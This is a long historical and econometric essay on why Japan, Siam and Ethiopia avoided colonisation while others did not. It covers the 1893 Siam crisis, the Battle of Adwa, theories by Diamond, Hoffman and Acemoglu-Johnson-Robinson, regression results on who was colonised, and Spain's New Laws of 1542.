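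In June 1858, Britain and France forced new treaties on China after defeating it again. A month later, the American consul, Townsend Harris, warned the shogunate that British and French fleets would come to Japan next and ask for more than he did. The shogunate signed his treaty and soon gave similar terms to the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and France. Japan opened more ports, accepted limits on its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. By signing without a fight, it avoided an indemnity and secured a ban on opium imports.

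The treaties badly damaged the shogun's authority at home. Men from Satsuma, a powerful southwestern domain, killed a British merchant in 1862, and British warships bombarded the domain's capital in 1863. Choshu, another powerful domain, fired on foreign ships, and a fleet from four countries destroyed its coastal guns in 1864. After these defeats both domains bought Western rifles and ships. In 1868, with two other domains, they overthrew the shogunate in the name of the emperor Meiji. They had campaigned against foreigners, but once in power they greatly extended the Westernisation that the shogunate had begun.

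The new government abolished the domains in 1871. By 1873 it had introduced a national currency, a land tax, compulsory schooling and conscription. These reforms gave Japan *state capacity*, meaning a government's ability to tax, raise armies and enforce its decisions. Peasants rioted against the reforms, some because of a rumour that officials were draining people's blood for foreigners to drink. Samurai who had lost their stipends rebelled too, and a conscript army crushed the last large revolt, in Satsuma, in 1877. The government also borrowed very little abroad before the late 1890s, so foreign creditors never gained control of its taxes the way they did in the Ottoman Empire.

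Western governments refused to close their consular courts until Japan had laws they recognised, so Japanese officials wrote new codes based on French and German models. Britain agreed to give up its courts in Japan in July 1894, about two weeks before Japan declared war on China, so Japan's victory in that war can't have been the reason. The change took effect in 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. Foreigners had been exempt from Japanese courts for about 40 years, compared with a century in China.

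### Why the same threat united Japan and divided China

Koyama and colleagues explain the contrast with China mainly by size. They model a country as a line of length L with an enemy at each end. A government's power fades by an amount b for each unit of distance from its base, and it needs power T at the frontier to stop an attack. One government based in the middle must therefore build power of T + bL/2, while two governments based at the two ends need only T each. If building power costs a fixed amount F plus the square of the power built, a simplified version of their model gives

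cost of one government = F + (T + bL/2)²

cost of two governments = 2F + 2T²

With F = 50, T = 10 and b = 1, a country of length 4 pays 194 under one government and 300 under two. A country of length 20 pays 450 under one government and still pays 300 under two. So when there are enemies on both sides, a small country gains by uniting and a large one gains by letting its regions defend themselves. China faced Russia on its northern land frontier and European navies off its southern coast, and after 1850 power shifted from Beijing to the provinces. The smallest states could not afford an adequate defence under either one government or two.

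The model plausibly explains why Japan's leaders agreed on centralisation faster than China's did. It is less useful for predicting which countries stayed independent. Burma and Madagascar were also middle-sized, and their rulers tried to centralise in response to European pressure, but both were colonised.

### Siam and the 1893 crisis

Siam's rulers had seen Britain take large parts of neighbouring Burma in 1826. King Mongkut, who came to the throne in 1851 after 27 years as a Buddhist monk, spoke English and had studied Western science. In 1855 he signed a treaty with Sir John Bowring, the governor of Hong Kong. It capped import duties at 3 percent and exempted British subjects from Siamese courts.

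Hopper argues in *Why Thailand was never colonized* that Europeans justified conquest by calling peoples uncivilised, and that Siam stayed independent largely because King Mongkut and his son Chulalongkorn displayed the signs of civilisation Europeans recognised. Mongkut publicised a stone inscription, supposedly from 1292, as evidence of an ancient literate kingdom, though some historians now suspect it is a fake. In 1868 he invited British and French officials to watch a solar eclipse that he had accurately predicted.

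Chulalongkorn's reforms went much deeper. Before him, the king's authority faded with distance, and rulers on the edges of the kingdom often paid tribute to more than one overlord. Chulalongkorn replaced this system with fixed provinces under officials from Bangkok. He also built schools and courts, created a standing army and gradually abolished slavery. His chief foreign adviser, Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, came from Belgium, which had no colonies in the region. The threat from Britain and France influenced where the state expanded first. *Reform, Rails, and Rice* (Paik and Vechbanyongratana, 2024) shows that Bangkok built railways into remote border regions that had long seemed unprofitable, because it needed officials there to keep control of the territory.

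Much of this work was unfinished or not yet begun when France demanded the land east of the Mekong River in 1893. *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam* (Jeshurun, 1970) reconstructs the crisis from British and French archives. In November 1892, Siam had asked Britain for what the Foreign Office called a "protectorate of a modified kind". The foreign secretary, Lord Rosebery, refused because he didn't want a quarrel with France. In April 1893 his officials advised the Siamese to give up part of the east bank "and save the rest".

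On 13 July two French gunboats forced their way past the forts at Paknam, at the mouth of the Chao Phraya River, and sailed on to Bangkok. Siam asked about British naval support, and Rosebery refused again. France then issued an ultimatum and blockaded the coast. Under the treaty signed that October (*Treaty and Convention between France and Siam*, in the Directory and Chronicle), Siam renounced all territory east of the Mekong and had to leave Battambang, Siem Reap and a strip along the river's west bank unfortified. Siam also had to pay an indemnity of three million francs.

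Britain took a much harder line over those two provinces than over the east bank. At the end of July Rosebery believed that France was about to annex them, which would have brought French troops within easy reach of Bangkok. Jeshurun concludes that only the threat of war stopped the annexation. Rosebery told the prime minister that a French Siam would put "another great military Power" on the frontier of British India, and that French tariffs would destroy Britain's near-monopoly of Siamese trade. He wanted Siam to be a *buffer state*, a country left independent so that two powers' territories don't meet.

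### The 1896 declaration

In August 1894 Rosebery's successor, Lord Kimberley, set out three options. Britain could abandon most of Siam to France and take the Malay Peninsula, guarantee Siam's independence jointly with France, or set up its own protectorate, which would need a large army. He preferred the guarantee but doubted that France would agree.

Siam had helped to make Britain confront the question. That July the British representative in Bangkok reported rumours that a Siamese prince was negotiating for a French protectorate. The Foreign Office apparently suspected that Siamese officials had been telling its representative alarming stories, but the report still frightened Kimberley into reviewing the whole policy. In March 1895 he had 130 Gurkha soldiers occupy a small town on the upper Mekong that France also claimed, intending to trade it for the guarantee.

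Lord Salisbury completed the agreement with France in January 1896. Britain and France each promised not to send troops into the Chao Phraya basin and some neighbouring valleys without the other's consent, according to the text that the American ambassador in Paris sent home with *Mr. Eustis to Mr. Olney*. They also agreed not to seek exclusive privileges there or help a third power do what they had promised not to do themselves. Siam was not a party to the agreement, which did not cover its eastern provinces or its territory in the Malay Peninsula.

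In his covering letter, *The Marquess of Salisbury to the Marquess of Dufferin and Ava*, Salisbury insisted that Britain still recognised Siam's right to all its territory. The Siamese legation tested this by advertising in English newspapers for Englishmen to serve as commissioners near the French border, but the Foreign Office promptly forbade it. Rosebery, by then out of office, read the Siamese view of the declaration and joked that he couldn't make head or tail of it and that "neither seems left to Siam".

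In 1904 Britain and France confirmed the arrangement and recognised each other's influence on either side of the protected basin (*Declaration between the United Kingdom and France concerning Siam*, published 1905). France took Battambang and Siem Reap in 1907, and Britain took four Malay states in 1909. In exchange, both gave up some of their legal privileges in Siam, mainly those of their Asian subjects. Hopper estimates that Siam gave up about 40 percent of its territory between 1893 and 1909.

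The archives give little support to Hopper's emphasis on civilised appearances. The British officials whom Jeshurun quotes worried about frontiers, trade and tariffs, and hardly mentioned whether Siam was civilised enough to deserve independence. Reform probably helped in a more practical way, because a government that kept order and protected trade gave Britain less reason to intervene as it had in Egypt.

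Jeshurun goes too far when he claims that only British and French records can explain Siam's survival in these years. His own evidence suggests that Siamese diplomats made Britain fear losing Siam to France. Britain and France drew the line, but Siam had some influence on the timing.

### Ethiopia and the Battle of Adwa

Ethiopia's first attempt to modernize ended in military defeat. Tewodros II became emperor in 1855, after decades in which regional lords had held most of the power. *Survey of Ethiopia's Survival* (Ethiopia Observer, 2023) quotes the historian Sven Rubenson's judgment that Tewodros wanted a "national revival" and a modern state. He made European missionaries cast cannons for him, then imprisoned several Europeans, including the British consul. In 1868 a British force marched inland with help from one of his rivals and stormed his fortress. Tewodros shot himself, and the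 British left Ethiopia.

Menelik II bought weapons instead of trying to make them. In 1889, the year he became emperor, he signed the Treaty of Wuchale with Italy, which had occupied the Red Sea coast. The Amharic text allowed him to use Italy's help in dealing with other governments, while the Italian text required him to, which would have made Ethiopia a protectorate. He took Italian money and rifles, then renounced the treaty in 1893. He bought more weapons from France and Russia, whose governments were happy to see Italy fail.

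CCCOnline's *The Counter-Examples*, a college textbook, treats Ethiopia and Japan as exceptions to the usual results of a Western monopoly on advanced technology. But the West had no monopoly on rifles. By 1896 Menelik's Ethiopian forces had roughly 80,000 rifles and about 40 cannons.

Italy also tried to divide Ethiopia by supporting discontented leaders in the northern province of Tigray. This approach had worked for Cortés and Clive. But in June 1894 the leading men of Tigray travelled to Addis Ababa and submitted to Menelik. When he called the country to arms in September 1895, nearly every province sent troops. His army at Adwa numbered between 73,000 and a little over 100,000. Perhaps 20,000 of them had only spears and swords.

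General Oreste Baratieri had between 14,500 and 17,800 men and 56 guns. By late February 1896 both armies were running out of food, and Baratieri knew that Menelik's would soon have to disperse. But the government in Rome wanted a victory, and his generals argued against retreat. On the night of 29 February he sent three columns through the mountains with a poor map. One marched several miles too far, and the next day the Ethiopians destroyed the scattered brigades one after another.

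| | Italian side | Ethiopian side |
|---|---|---|
| Troops at Adwa | 14,500–17,800 | 73,000–100,000 or more |
| Artillery | 56 guns | About 40 guns |
| Killed | About 6,000 | 3,900–7,000 |
| Captured | About 3,900 | Few |

More than a third of the men on the Italian side were killed at Adwa. The two armies lost roughly equal numbers, whereas at Omdurman two years later the defenders lost more than 200 men for each one they killed. Menelik had closed most of the gap in infantry weapons, and his larger army made up for the rest. He was also lucky, since he might have had to send his army home if Baratieri had waited another week or two. Crowds rioted in Italian cities, the government fell, and in October Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence. Menelik let Italy keep Eritrea because his army was hungry and he did not want to provoke a larger war.

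The gap had reopened by the time Italy invaded again in October 1935. At Amba Aradam in February 1936, about 70,000 Italian troops with 280 guns, 5,000 machine guns and 170 aircraft attacked about 80,000 Ethiopians with 18 guns and 400 machine guns. The Italians had about 800 casualties and the Ethiopians about 18,000. Italy also used poison gas. It occupied the country from May 1936 until 1941, when British and Ethiopian forces drove it out.

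### Four advantages in survivors and losers

Historians commonly offer four explanations for survival: time to learn from other people's defeats, a state able to tax and mobilise, access to the stronger side's weapons, and rivalry between stronger powers. The ratings below are rough, and specialists would dispute some of them.

| Case | Time to learn | Able to tax and mobilise | Foreign weapons | Protective rivalry | Result |
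|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1853–1911 | Yes | Strong after 1871 | Yes | Some | Independent |
| Siam, 1893–1909 | Yes | Moderate | Some | Strong, for the heartland | Independent, but smaller |
| Ethiopia, 1896 | Yes | Enough for one campaign | Yes | Some | Independent |
| Ethiopia, 1935–1936 | Yes | Moderate | Too few | No | Occupied for five years |
| Burma, 1885 | Yes | Moderate | Some | No | British colony |
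| Madagascar, 1895 | Yes | Moderate | Yes | Ended in 1890 | French colony |
| Egypt, 1882 | Yes | Strong, but bankrupt | Yes | Failed | British occupation |
| Hawaii, 1893–1898 | Yes | Moderate | Some | No | American annexation |

Every government in the table knew what industrial armies could do, so time to learn doesn't distinguish the two groups. That time helped most when a government could learn from another country's defeat. Japan could study China's wars before it had lost anything itself. Burma learned from its own defeats in 1826 and 1852, through which it lost its entire coast. King Mindon, who ruled from 1853 to 1878, then built telegraph lines and factories and put officials on salaries. But Britain now held the ports he needed to import weapons and the rice lands that would have helped pay for them.

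State capacity mattered a great deal in Japan and Ethiopia but can't explain Siam's survival. Siam couldn't stop two gunboats in 1893. Madagascar's government, which ruled most of the island, was arguably no weaker than Siam's. It had written law codes, many schools and a conscript army with modern rifles. But it also relied on unpaid forced labour, which its subjects resented, and many soldiers deserted when France invaded in 1895.

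### Copying weapons

Copying technology was a common defence, and it often failed. Egypt tried it before Japan did. In the 1820s and 1830s its governor, Muhammad Ali, built arms factories and a conscript army trained by French instructors, and that army twice defeated the Ottoman sultan's. This alarmed Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia, which intervened to protect the sultan and in 1841 forced Muhammad Ali to accept a limit of 18,000 soldiers. His successors modernised with borrowed money, and their debts led to the British invasion of 1882.

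Buying weapons worked best when rival sellers competed and the weapon was easy to use. Menelik could arm peasants with French rifles without building a factory. He could not have bought an air force the same way, because aircraft need trained pilots, mechanics, spare parts and fuel. In 1935 Ethiopia had trouble buying even simple weapons because Britain and France held up sales. Japan was much safer because it had built its own arsenals, though it still fought Russia in 1904 and 1905 with British-built battleships.

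### When rivalry protected a country

Rivalry between colonial powers distinguishes the states that stayed independent from those that were conquered better than the other three advantages do, but it could also speed up a conquest. King Thibaw of Burma signed a commercial treaty with France in January 1885 and seems to have hoped for weapons and support. France was too far away and too busy in Vietnam to help him. His approach to France alarmed Britain, which used Burma's dispute with a timber company as a pretext to invade in November. British forces took the capital in about two weeks.

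Rival powers could also trade weak countries between them. In August 1890 Britain recognised a French protectorate over Madagascar, and France recognised a British one over Zanzibar. The two governments later used the same kind of document to protect Siam's heartland. In 1896 a member of Parliament asked whether the Siam declaration was as binding as a formal convention. The minister George Curzon replied that it was and cited the 1890 agreement as the precedent for its form, according to Hansard.

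A guarantee also restrained only the powers that made it. In 1843 Britain and France promised never to take possession of Hawaii, and they kept their word. The United States declined to join them. By 1890 epidemics had reduced the Native Hawaiian population from several hundred thousand to about 40,000, and American sugar planters dominated the economy. In January 1893 a group of mostly American businessmen overthrew the queen while American marines stood nearby. The United States annexed the islands in 1898.

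Rivalry that protects a weaker country is much easier to identify afterwards than in advance. Britain and France both had large interests in Egypt, and neither wanted the other to control the Suez Canal, so in 1875 Egypt looked as safe as Siam did twenty years later. But in the summer of 1882 the French parliament refused to pay for an expedition, and Britain invaded alone. An observer who knew only that two powers were competing over a country could not have predicted whether they would preserve it, divide it or race to take it.

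Rivalry among the powers helped Japan and Ethiopia stay independent, but it was not enough by itself. Britain used warships to pressure a Russian crew into leaving the Japanese island of Tsushima in 1861, and French and Russian sales armed Menelik. Britain, however, favoured Italy's claims in Ethiopia, partly to keep France away from the Nile. Conquering either country also seemed likely to take more money and lives than the gains justified. Japan had over 30 million people and already traded on terms the powers liked, and Italian voters would not accept another defeat like Adwa. By 1935 Mussolini was willing to accept the losses, and competition among the powers now worked against Ethiopia. Britain and France wanted his help against Germany, so they left oil out of their sanctions and kept the Suez Canal open to his troopships.

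### What survival cost, and who paid

The main thing Siam gave up to stay independent was land, and many of the people who lived there were Lao, Khmer or Malay. Japan and Siam both had to trade on terms set by foreign powers for decades.

Much of the remaining harm fell on other peoples. In 1876, 23 years after Perry's arrival, Japan sent warships to Korea and made it sign a treaty that opened its ports and exempted Japanese residents from Korean courts. Japan annexed the Ryukyu kingdom in 1879, took Taiwan from China in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910. Japanese settlers on the northern island of Hokkaido took the land of the Ainu, who had lived by hunting and fishing. As Siam centralised, it removed the hereditary rulers of tributary states, including the Malay sultanate of Patani in 1902.

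Menelik roughly doubled his empire by conquering peoples to the south who had few guns. The ivory, coffee and taxes he took from them helped pay for the rifles he used against Italy. His soldiers often settled on the conquered land and forced the farmers to work for them. In 1897, the year after Adwa, his armies conquered the kingdom of Kaffa, and its last king spent the rest of his life as a prisoner.

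## Geography, institutions and technology as explanations of who was colonised

Japan, Siam and Ethiopia had farming and organised government for many centuries before Europeans threatened them, but so did India and Egypt, which lost their independence. These few cases can't show whether a longer history of farming and government affected the outcome, so economists have looked for patterns across countries. The main theories behind this work explain different things. Jared Diamond explains why some continents had better technology than others. The economic historian Philip Hoffman explains why western Europe pulled ahead in war. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson mainly explain what kinds of colonies Europeans established.

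### Crops, animals and continents

Diamond's argument in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* starts with how few wild species are suited to farming, which needs plants worth sowing and animals that will breed in captivity. Diamond counts 14 large mammals domesticated before the twentieth century. Thirteen had wild ancestors in Eurasia or North Africa, and the other, the llama and alpaca counted together, had its wild ancestor in South America.

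The shape of the continents then affected how far crops and animals spread. Eurasia stretches mainly from east to west, so a crop could grow thousands of miles from its origin in similar seasons and day lengths. Wheat and sheep from the Middle East reached both Ireland and India. The Americas stretch from north to south, so crops had to adapt to new climates as they spread. Tropics and deserts also slowed the movement of animals and ideas. People in Mexico put wheels on toys but had no animal to pull a cart, and the wheel never reached the Incas, who had llamas.

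A farming surplus feeds people who don't farm, such as smiths, soldiers and officials. Societies that began farming early therefore tended to develop states, writing and metal weapons early. People who lived close together and near livestock also caught new infections, and the survivors carried them to continents where nobody was immune.

This chain of causes fits Cajamarca well, since Pizarro's horses and steel came from Eurasia. It explains much less about what happened within Eurasia. The Middle East had the oldest farming in the world, yet Britain and France later ruled much of it. Diamond suggests that mountains and seas kept Europe divided into competing states, while China was usually united. Hoffman developed a similar idea into a full theory.

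### War between European rulers

In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), Hoffman treats war between rulers as a tournament. Two rulers compete for a prize worth P, such as territory or glory. Each decides how much armed force to raise, and his chance of winning equals his share of the total. If a unit of force costs the first ruler c₁ and the second c₂, the two together raise

total force = P / (c₁ + c₂)

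With a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 each, the two rulers raise 50 units. If rebellious nobles or weak tax systems double both costs, they raise only 25. Keeping an army also has a fixed cost, so a ruler whose costs are far above his rival's does better to stay out, in which case there is no war.

Hoffman adds that armies improve their weapons by using them. Gunpowder technology should therefore advance fastest where rulers fight often, can raise money easily, rely on guns and can copy each other's improvements. He argues that only western Europe met all four conditions for centuries. China was often a single empire with no equally powerful state nearby, and its most dangerous enemies were steppe horsemen, against whom early guns were of limited use. Indian rulers fought constantly but found it politically hard to raise taxes. Japan improved its guns rapidly during its sixteenth-century civil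 wars, but progress largely stopped once a single ruler had won.

The theory explains Buxar, where both sides had guns. It explains less well why, as Sharman points out, Europeans controlled so little of Asia and Africa before 1800, even though they had been refining their guns for three hundred years by then. The theory is also about the attackers, so it can't explain why Burma became a colony and neighbouring Siam did not, since Britain's guns were equally good in both places.

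### Settler colonies and extractive colonies

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argued in a 2001 article that disease decided where Europeans settled. Europeans moved in large numbers to places where they could expect to survive, and set up institutions there that protected property. Where malaria and yellow fever made settlement deadly, as in much of sub-Saharan Africa, they followed what *Historical Development* (2022) calls an "extractive strategy" of taking resources without building such protections. Early institutions tended to last, and according to the article they still explain much of the difference in income between former colonies.

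Because the sample contains only former colonies, the theory can't explain which societies escaped colonisation, but it is relevant to what happened to those that didn't. Where the climate was healthy for settlers, the outcome was often disastrous for the people whose land they wanted, as in Tasmania.

The same three economists also found a "reversal of fortune". Among the regions Europeans colonised, those that were relatively rich in 1500, such as Mexico and India, tend to be poorer today than those that were relatively poor then, such as Australia and the United States. Diamond reports in *Reversals of national fortune, and social science methodologies* that the reversal disappears when researchers follow populations instead of places. The United States became rich, but most of its people descend from newcomers. Ertan and colleagues found that places colonised early tend to have higher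 incomes today, but they warn that the benefits may have gone mainly to the settlers' descendants.

To test their theory, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson needed to separate the effect of institutions on income from the effect of income on institutions. They used settler mortality as an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that affects the outcome only through the cause being studied. Their model has two equations:

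r = βm + v

y = αr + e

Here m is the logarithm of the death rate that European settlers would have faced, r is protection against having property seized, y is the logarithm of income per head, and v and e cover everything else. The method estimates α by dividing the total effect of mortality on income by β, mortality's effect on property protection. If the total effect is −0.6, α is 1 when β is −0.6 but 4 when β is −0.15. The estimate of α is therefore unreliable when β is small or uncertain.

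### The dispute over settler deaths

In a comment also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Albouy (2012) argued that the mortality figures were too poor to support this calculation. Only 28 of the 64 countries had a death rate from within their own borders. The original researchers assigned the other 36 a rate from somewhere they judged similar. For 16 Latin American countries, they started from the deaths of 19 bishops in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and multiplied the rates by 4.25 to match the death rate of French soldiers in Mexico. For Mali, they took the 49 percent death rate of an expedition during a two-month yellow fever epidemic and multiplied it by six to get an annual rate of 2,940 deaths per 1,000 people.

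Albouy also found that the figures mixed soldiers in barracks with soldiers on campaign, who had worse food and water and died of disease much more often. The campaign rates came more often from countries that are now poor, which made the theory look stronger than it was. In the original data, with a correction for countries that share a rate, β is −0.61 with a standard error of 0.17. When Albouy dropped the 36 borrowed rates and controlled for the type of source, β shrank to −0.35 with a standard error of 0.22, which is no longer statistically significant. Controlling for latitude as well shrank it to −0.21.

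Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) replied that Albouy had discarded almost 60 percent of their sample, including all of Latin America, despite good evidence of how many Europeans died there. They said he had coded the campaigns inconsistently, and that their result became stronger when they limited the influence of extreme values. Auer (2007) had proposed predicting each country's settler mortality from the geography of disease instead. That reduces the dependence on faulty records, but climate and malaria may also affect incomes directly, as the economist Jeffrey Sachs has argued.

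Albouy's criticisms seriously weaken the estimate of how much institutions matter, but they do much less to weaken the simpler claim that few Europeans settled where fevers were likely to kill them. Settlement also depended on colonial policy. Frankema, Green and Hillbom (2016) compared West, East and Southern Africa and found that the success of European farming depended on whether colonial governments gave settlers access to land and, above all, to African workers.

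### A model of who was colonised

Ertan and colleagues tested whether a country's early development, location and diseases predict whether western Europeans colonised it. They used a *logit model*, which suits outcomes that either happen or don't. It works with *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A country with a 90 percent chance of becoming a colony has odds of 9 to 1. If p is the chance of colonisation, the model is

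ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ agriculture + b₂ state history + b₃ technology + b₄ sea distance + b₅ land route + b₆ land distance + b₇ latitude + b₈ malaria

The first three variables describe each country before Europeans expanded. Agriculture is the number of centuries since people there came to rely on farming. State history is an index, from 0 to 1, of how far organised, locally based states governed the area between the years 1 and 1500. Technology is an index based on whether people in 1500 used things such as writing, ploughs, firearms and steel.

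Most of the other variables measure how easily Europeans could reach a place. Sea distance is measured from Camaret, a port at the north-western tip of France, along the routes ships used before the Suez and Panama canals opened. Land route indicates whether Europeans usually had to cross land to get there, and land distance is how far they had to cross. Latitude is the distance from the equator in degrees, and malaria measures how well local conditions suit the disease.

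The table gives the coefficients from the full model. To make them comparable, the last column shows how the odds change if a country is one standard deviation higher on a variable and the same on all the others. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average, about 25 centuries for agriculture and 13 degrees for latitude.

| Variable | Coefficient | Statistically significant? | Change in the odds of colonisation |
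|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | −0.035 | At the 10% level | −59% |
| State history | −1.26 | No | −34% |
| Technology in 1500 | +1.17 | No | +37% |
| Sea distance | −0.34 | At the 1% level | −72% |
| Land route | +0.23 | No | +10% |
| Land distance | −3.70 | At the 10% level | −63% |
| Latitude | −0.14 | At the 1% level | −84% |
| Malaria | −0.10 | No | −56% |

The coefficient for agriculture means that each extra century of farming multiplies the odds of becoming a colony by e^(−0.035), or about 0.97. Ten extra centuries multiply them by 0.70, a modest difference that would lower a 90 percent chance of becoming a colony to 86 percent.

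However, countries differed by much more than a thousand years in how long they had farmed. Those that western Europeans never colonised had farmed for about 7,000 years on average, compared with 3,100 for those colonised before 1842. Farming for 3,900 years longer reduces a 90 percent chance of being colonised to about 70 percent. On the technology index, the never-colonised countries averaged 0.64 and those colonised before 1842 averaged 0.23.

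Societies with a long history of farming usually also had old states and advanced technology, so the model can't separate the effects of the three well. When Ertan and colleagues entered each measure without the other two, all three significantly reduced the odds of being colonised. The positive sign for technology when all three are included therefore does not mean that better technology attracted conquerors.

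In the distance results, a mile over land protected a country about 11 to 16 times as much as a mile by sea, which roughly matches some estimates of how much more land transport cost before railways. The latitude result is harder to explain. Sugar and other valuable crops drew Europeans to the tropics, but Canada and New Zealand became colonies too. The result may partly reflect the location of many escapees, such as Mongolia and Kazakhstan, in the northern interior of Asia.

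### How much early development explains

The usual measure of fit for such a model, the pseudo R², is 0 if the model predicts no better than giving every country the same 83 percent chance, and 1 if it predicts every outcome with certainty. Ertan and colleagues got 0.56 for the full model, 0.25 with only the three early-development measures, and 0.51 without them.

Under the standard definition, these pseudo R² values can be converted into the average probability (a geometric mean) that each model assigned to what actually happened. That average is 63 percent for a model that gives every country the same chance of being colonised, 71 percent with early development alone, 80 percent with geography and disease alone, and 82 percent for the full model.

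Ertan and colleagues conclude that early development explains about a quarter of the variation and the other factors roughly another quarter. But that split depends on counting early development first. If geography and disease are counted first, they explain 51% of the variation and early development adds only about 5%, because the two sets of factors mostly predict the same thing. Neither order is the correct one, since the data can't show which factor was responsible for the part they share.

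The same variables also explain 46 percent of the variation in colonisation dates among the 92 colonised countries. A country that scored one standard deviation higher on technology in 1500 had a predicted colonisation date about 75 years later. A one-standard-deviation increase in malaria delayed the predicted date by about 80 years. Malaria had no significant effect on whether a country was colonised at all, which suggests that tropical disease mostly postponed conquest.

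### The weaker result in Africa and Asia

Every country in the Americas and Oceania became a colony, and most of them had low scores for early development, so they contribute heavily to the finding that less developed countries were more likely to be colonised. But many of them also suffered devastating epidemics, which the malaria variable doesn't measure.

Ertan and colleagues reran the model on the 81 countries in Africa and Asia and reported the results in an appendix table. Once the model controls for geography, early development no longer significantly predicts which countries escaped colonisation. The researchers describe the results as qualitatively similar to those for the whole world, and the pseudo R² is almost unchanged at 0.55. That description is too generous to their main hypothesis, because geography now accounts for most of the model's predictive power. The results for the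 timing of colonisation support the hypothesis better, since all three development measures remain significant. However, those measures alone explain only 7 percent of the variation in dates.

According to the abstract of the 2016 journal version, Ertan and colleagues found that early development remained significant with other measures and methods, while the effects of geography depended more on which countries were included. The earlier appendix table is therefore a warning about one version of the model, and better measures may have strengthened the result for early development.

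If the weaker result is right, it removes some of the support for the claim that technological inequality decides outcomes. In Africa and Asia, a country's distance from Europe and from the equator would then predict its fate better than how advanced it was in 1500. The lack of significance could mean that technology mattered little, or that Europe's lead had grown so large by the 1880s that it overwhelmed old and new states alike, so differences among them no longer predicted the outcome. The regression can't distinguish these explanations, since every country in it faced much the same attackers. Battles such as Omdurman favour the second explanation for Africa.

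### Productive land

The development measures all concern how well a country could resist colonisation, whereas *Land productivity and colonization* (2022) examines how much Europeans had to gain from it. Using data on 136 present-day countries between 1462 and 1922, it finds that places with naturally productive land were more likely to be colonised and stayed colonies for longer. Earlier research had linked older farming, longer statehood and better technology to later colonisation, but several of the factors it used became insignificant once the analysis included land productivity.

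It suggests two reasons: colonists had to feed themselves at once, and Europe was short of food and raw materials that good land could supply. Both fit Tasmania, where war followed the spread of sheep farming onto the grasslands, and southern Chile, where the land's low value to Spain helped the Mapuche stay independent. Productive land can't be the whole explanation, though, because it also fed large populations that could defend it. No European state colonised the Yangzi valley, for example, although it had some of the richest farmland in the world.

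Still, the result is a problem for predicting conquest from a technological gap alone. Of two societies equally far behind Europe, one could be conquered and the other not, because only one had something Europeans wanted enough to pay for an invasion.

### Borders, neighbours and dates

Modern countries are a skewed sample of past societies, because conquest helped to create them. A dataset of modern countries includes Thailand, because Siam survived, but omits Patani, which Siam absorbed. States that absorbed their neighbours are more likely to be in the data, which makes old and centralised states look safer than they were.

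The number of escapees is also very small. A common rule of thumb is that a logit model needs at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for each variable. Eight variables would require 80 escapees, but Ertan and colleagues have 19. A few countries can therefore change the results. When Ertan and colleagues removed Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria, the pseudo R² for early development alone rose from 0.25 to 0.45. These five countries have some of the oldest farming in the world but still became colonies.

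Seven of the countries counted as escaping colonisation had come under Russian rule. A land empire reached them first, so their distance from the Atlantic ports did not protect them from conquest. When Ertan and colleagues left out the former Soviet countries, the full model's pseudo R² fell to 0.50, so part of its success came from predicting which empire would rule a country rather than whether any would.

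As with the simple count, neighbouring countries are not independent cases. A reader's comment on the statistics blog post *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024) cites work by the economist Morgan Kelly that casts doubt on a wide range of studies linking the distant past to the present. Kelly's simplest advice is to plot the data and distrust any result that is not visible in the plot. In a plot of colonisation against early development, much of the pattern would come from the contrast between the Americas and East Asia, which might differ for many other reasons.

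Finally, technology in 1500 is an indirect measure of what countries could do when they were colonised, which for more than half of them was in 1842 or later. An index fixed in 1500 gives Ethiopia the same score for its victory in 1896 as for its defeat in 1936. The index is still of some use, because technological differences can last for a very long time. The economists who built it also measured technology in 1000 BC and AD 0, and *Our Research*, a summary from New York University's Development Research Institute, calls the differences "surprisingly persistent". But random errors in a measure usually make its effect look smaller than it is, so the regressions may understate how much technology mattered at conquest.

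## Laws, treaties and humanitarian movements as restraints on colonisers

These regressions don't measure moral opposition to conquest, but in most colonial empires some people argued that conquest was wrong or needed limits, and several times they persuaded a government to act. If the resulting laws often protected the weaker party, then outcomes depended partly on what the stronger side valued, and anyone comparing these cases with AI would have to ask whether AI would hold human values.

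Before an objection raised in Madrid or London could help anyone in the colonies, enough influential people at home had to share it, a ruler or parliament had to turn it into law, and someone had to enforce that law against colonists who would lose by it. Reformers often won support and got laws passed, but then failed to get them enforced.

### The New Laws of 1542

Spanish conquerors in the Americas lived off the *encomienda*, a royal grant of tribute and labour from particular native communities. The holder owed these people protection and Christian teaching, but many holders treated them as slaves. In 1511 a Dominican friar, Antonio de Montesinos, denounced the colonists of Hispaniola in a sermon. The Laws of Burgos followed in 1512 and required colonists to feed their workers and give them rest, but the inspectors who enforced the laws could hold encomiendas themselves.

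Bartolomé de las Casas had held an encomienda. He gave it up, became a Dominican and spent much of the next fifty years lobbying the Spanish court. In 1542 he presented the court with a horrifying account of the conquests, and that November Charles V issued the New Laws. They banned further enslavement of native people and took encomiendas away from officials and clergy. They also prevented colonists from leaving encomiendas to their heirs, so the institution would have disappeared within about a generation. Charles also had a selfish reason to want this, because hereditary encomiendas would have created a nobility he could not control from across an ocean.

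Blasco Núñez Vela, the first viceroy of Peru, arrived in 1544 and insisted on enforcing the laws. One clause, which took encomiendas from everyone responsible for the recent fighting between the conquerors, threatened nearly every leading Spaniard in Peru. They rallied to Gonzalo Pizarro, Francisco's half-brother. The viceroy's own judges arrested him and put him on a ship, but he escaped and raised an army. Gonzalo's men killed him in battle near Quito in January 1546. In Mexico, the official who had come to enforce the laws suspended the most unpopular clauses, and the colonists did not revolt.

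Charles had already repealed the inheritance rule in October 1545. His next envoy to Peru, Pedro de la Gasca, offered pardons to Gonzalo's followers, won over much of his army and had Gonzalo executed in 1548. The Crown regained control of Peru, but only after giving up the rule the colonists hated most. La Gasca then rewarded loyal Spaniards with encomiendas.

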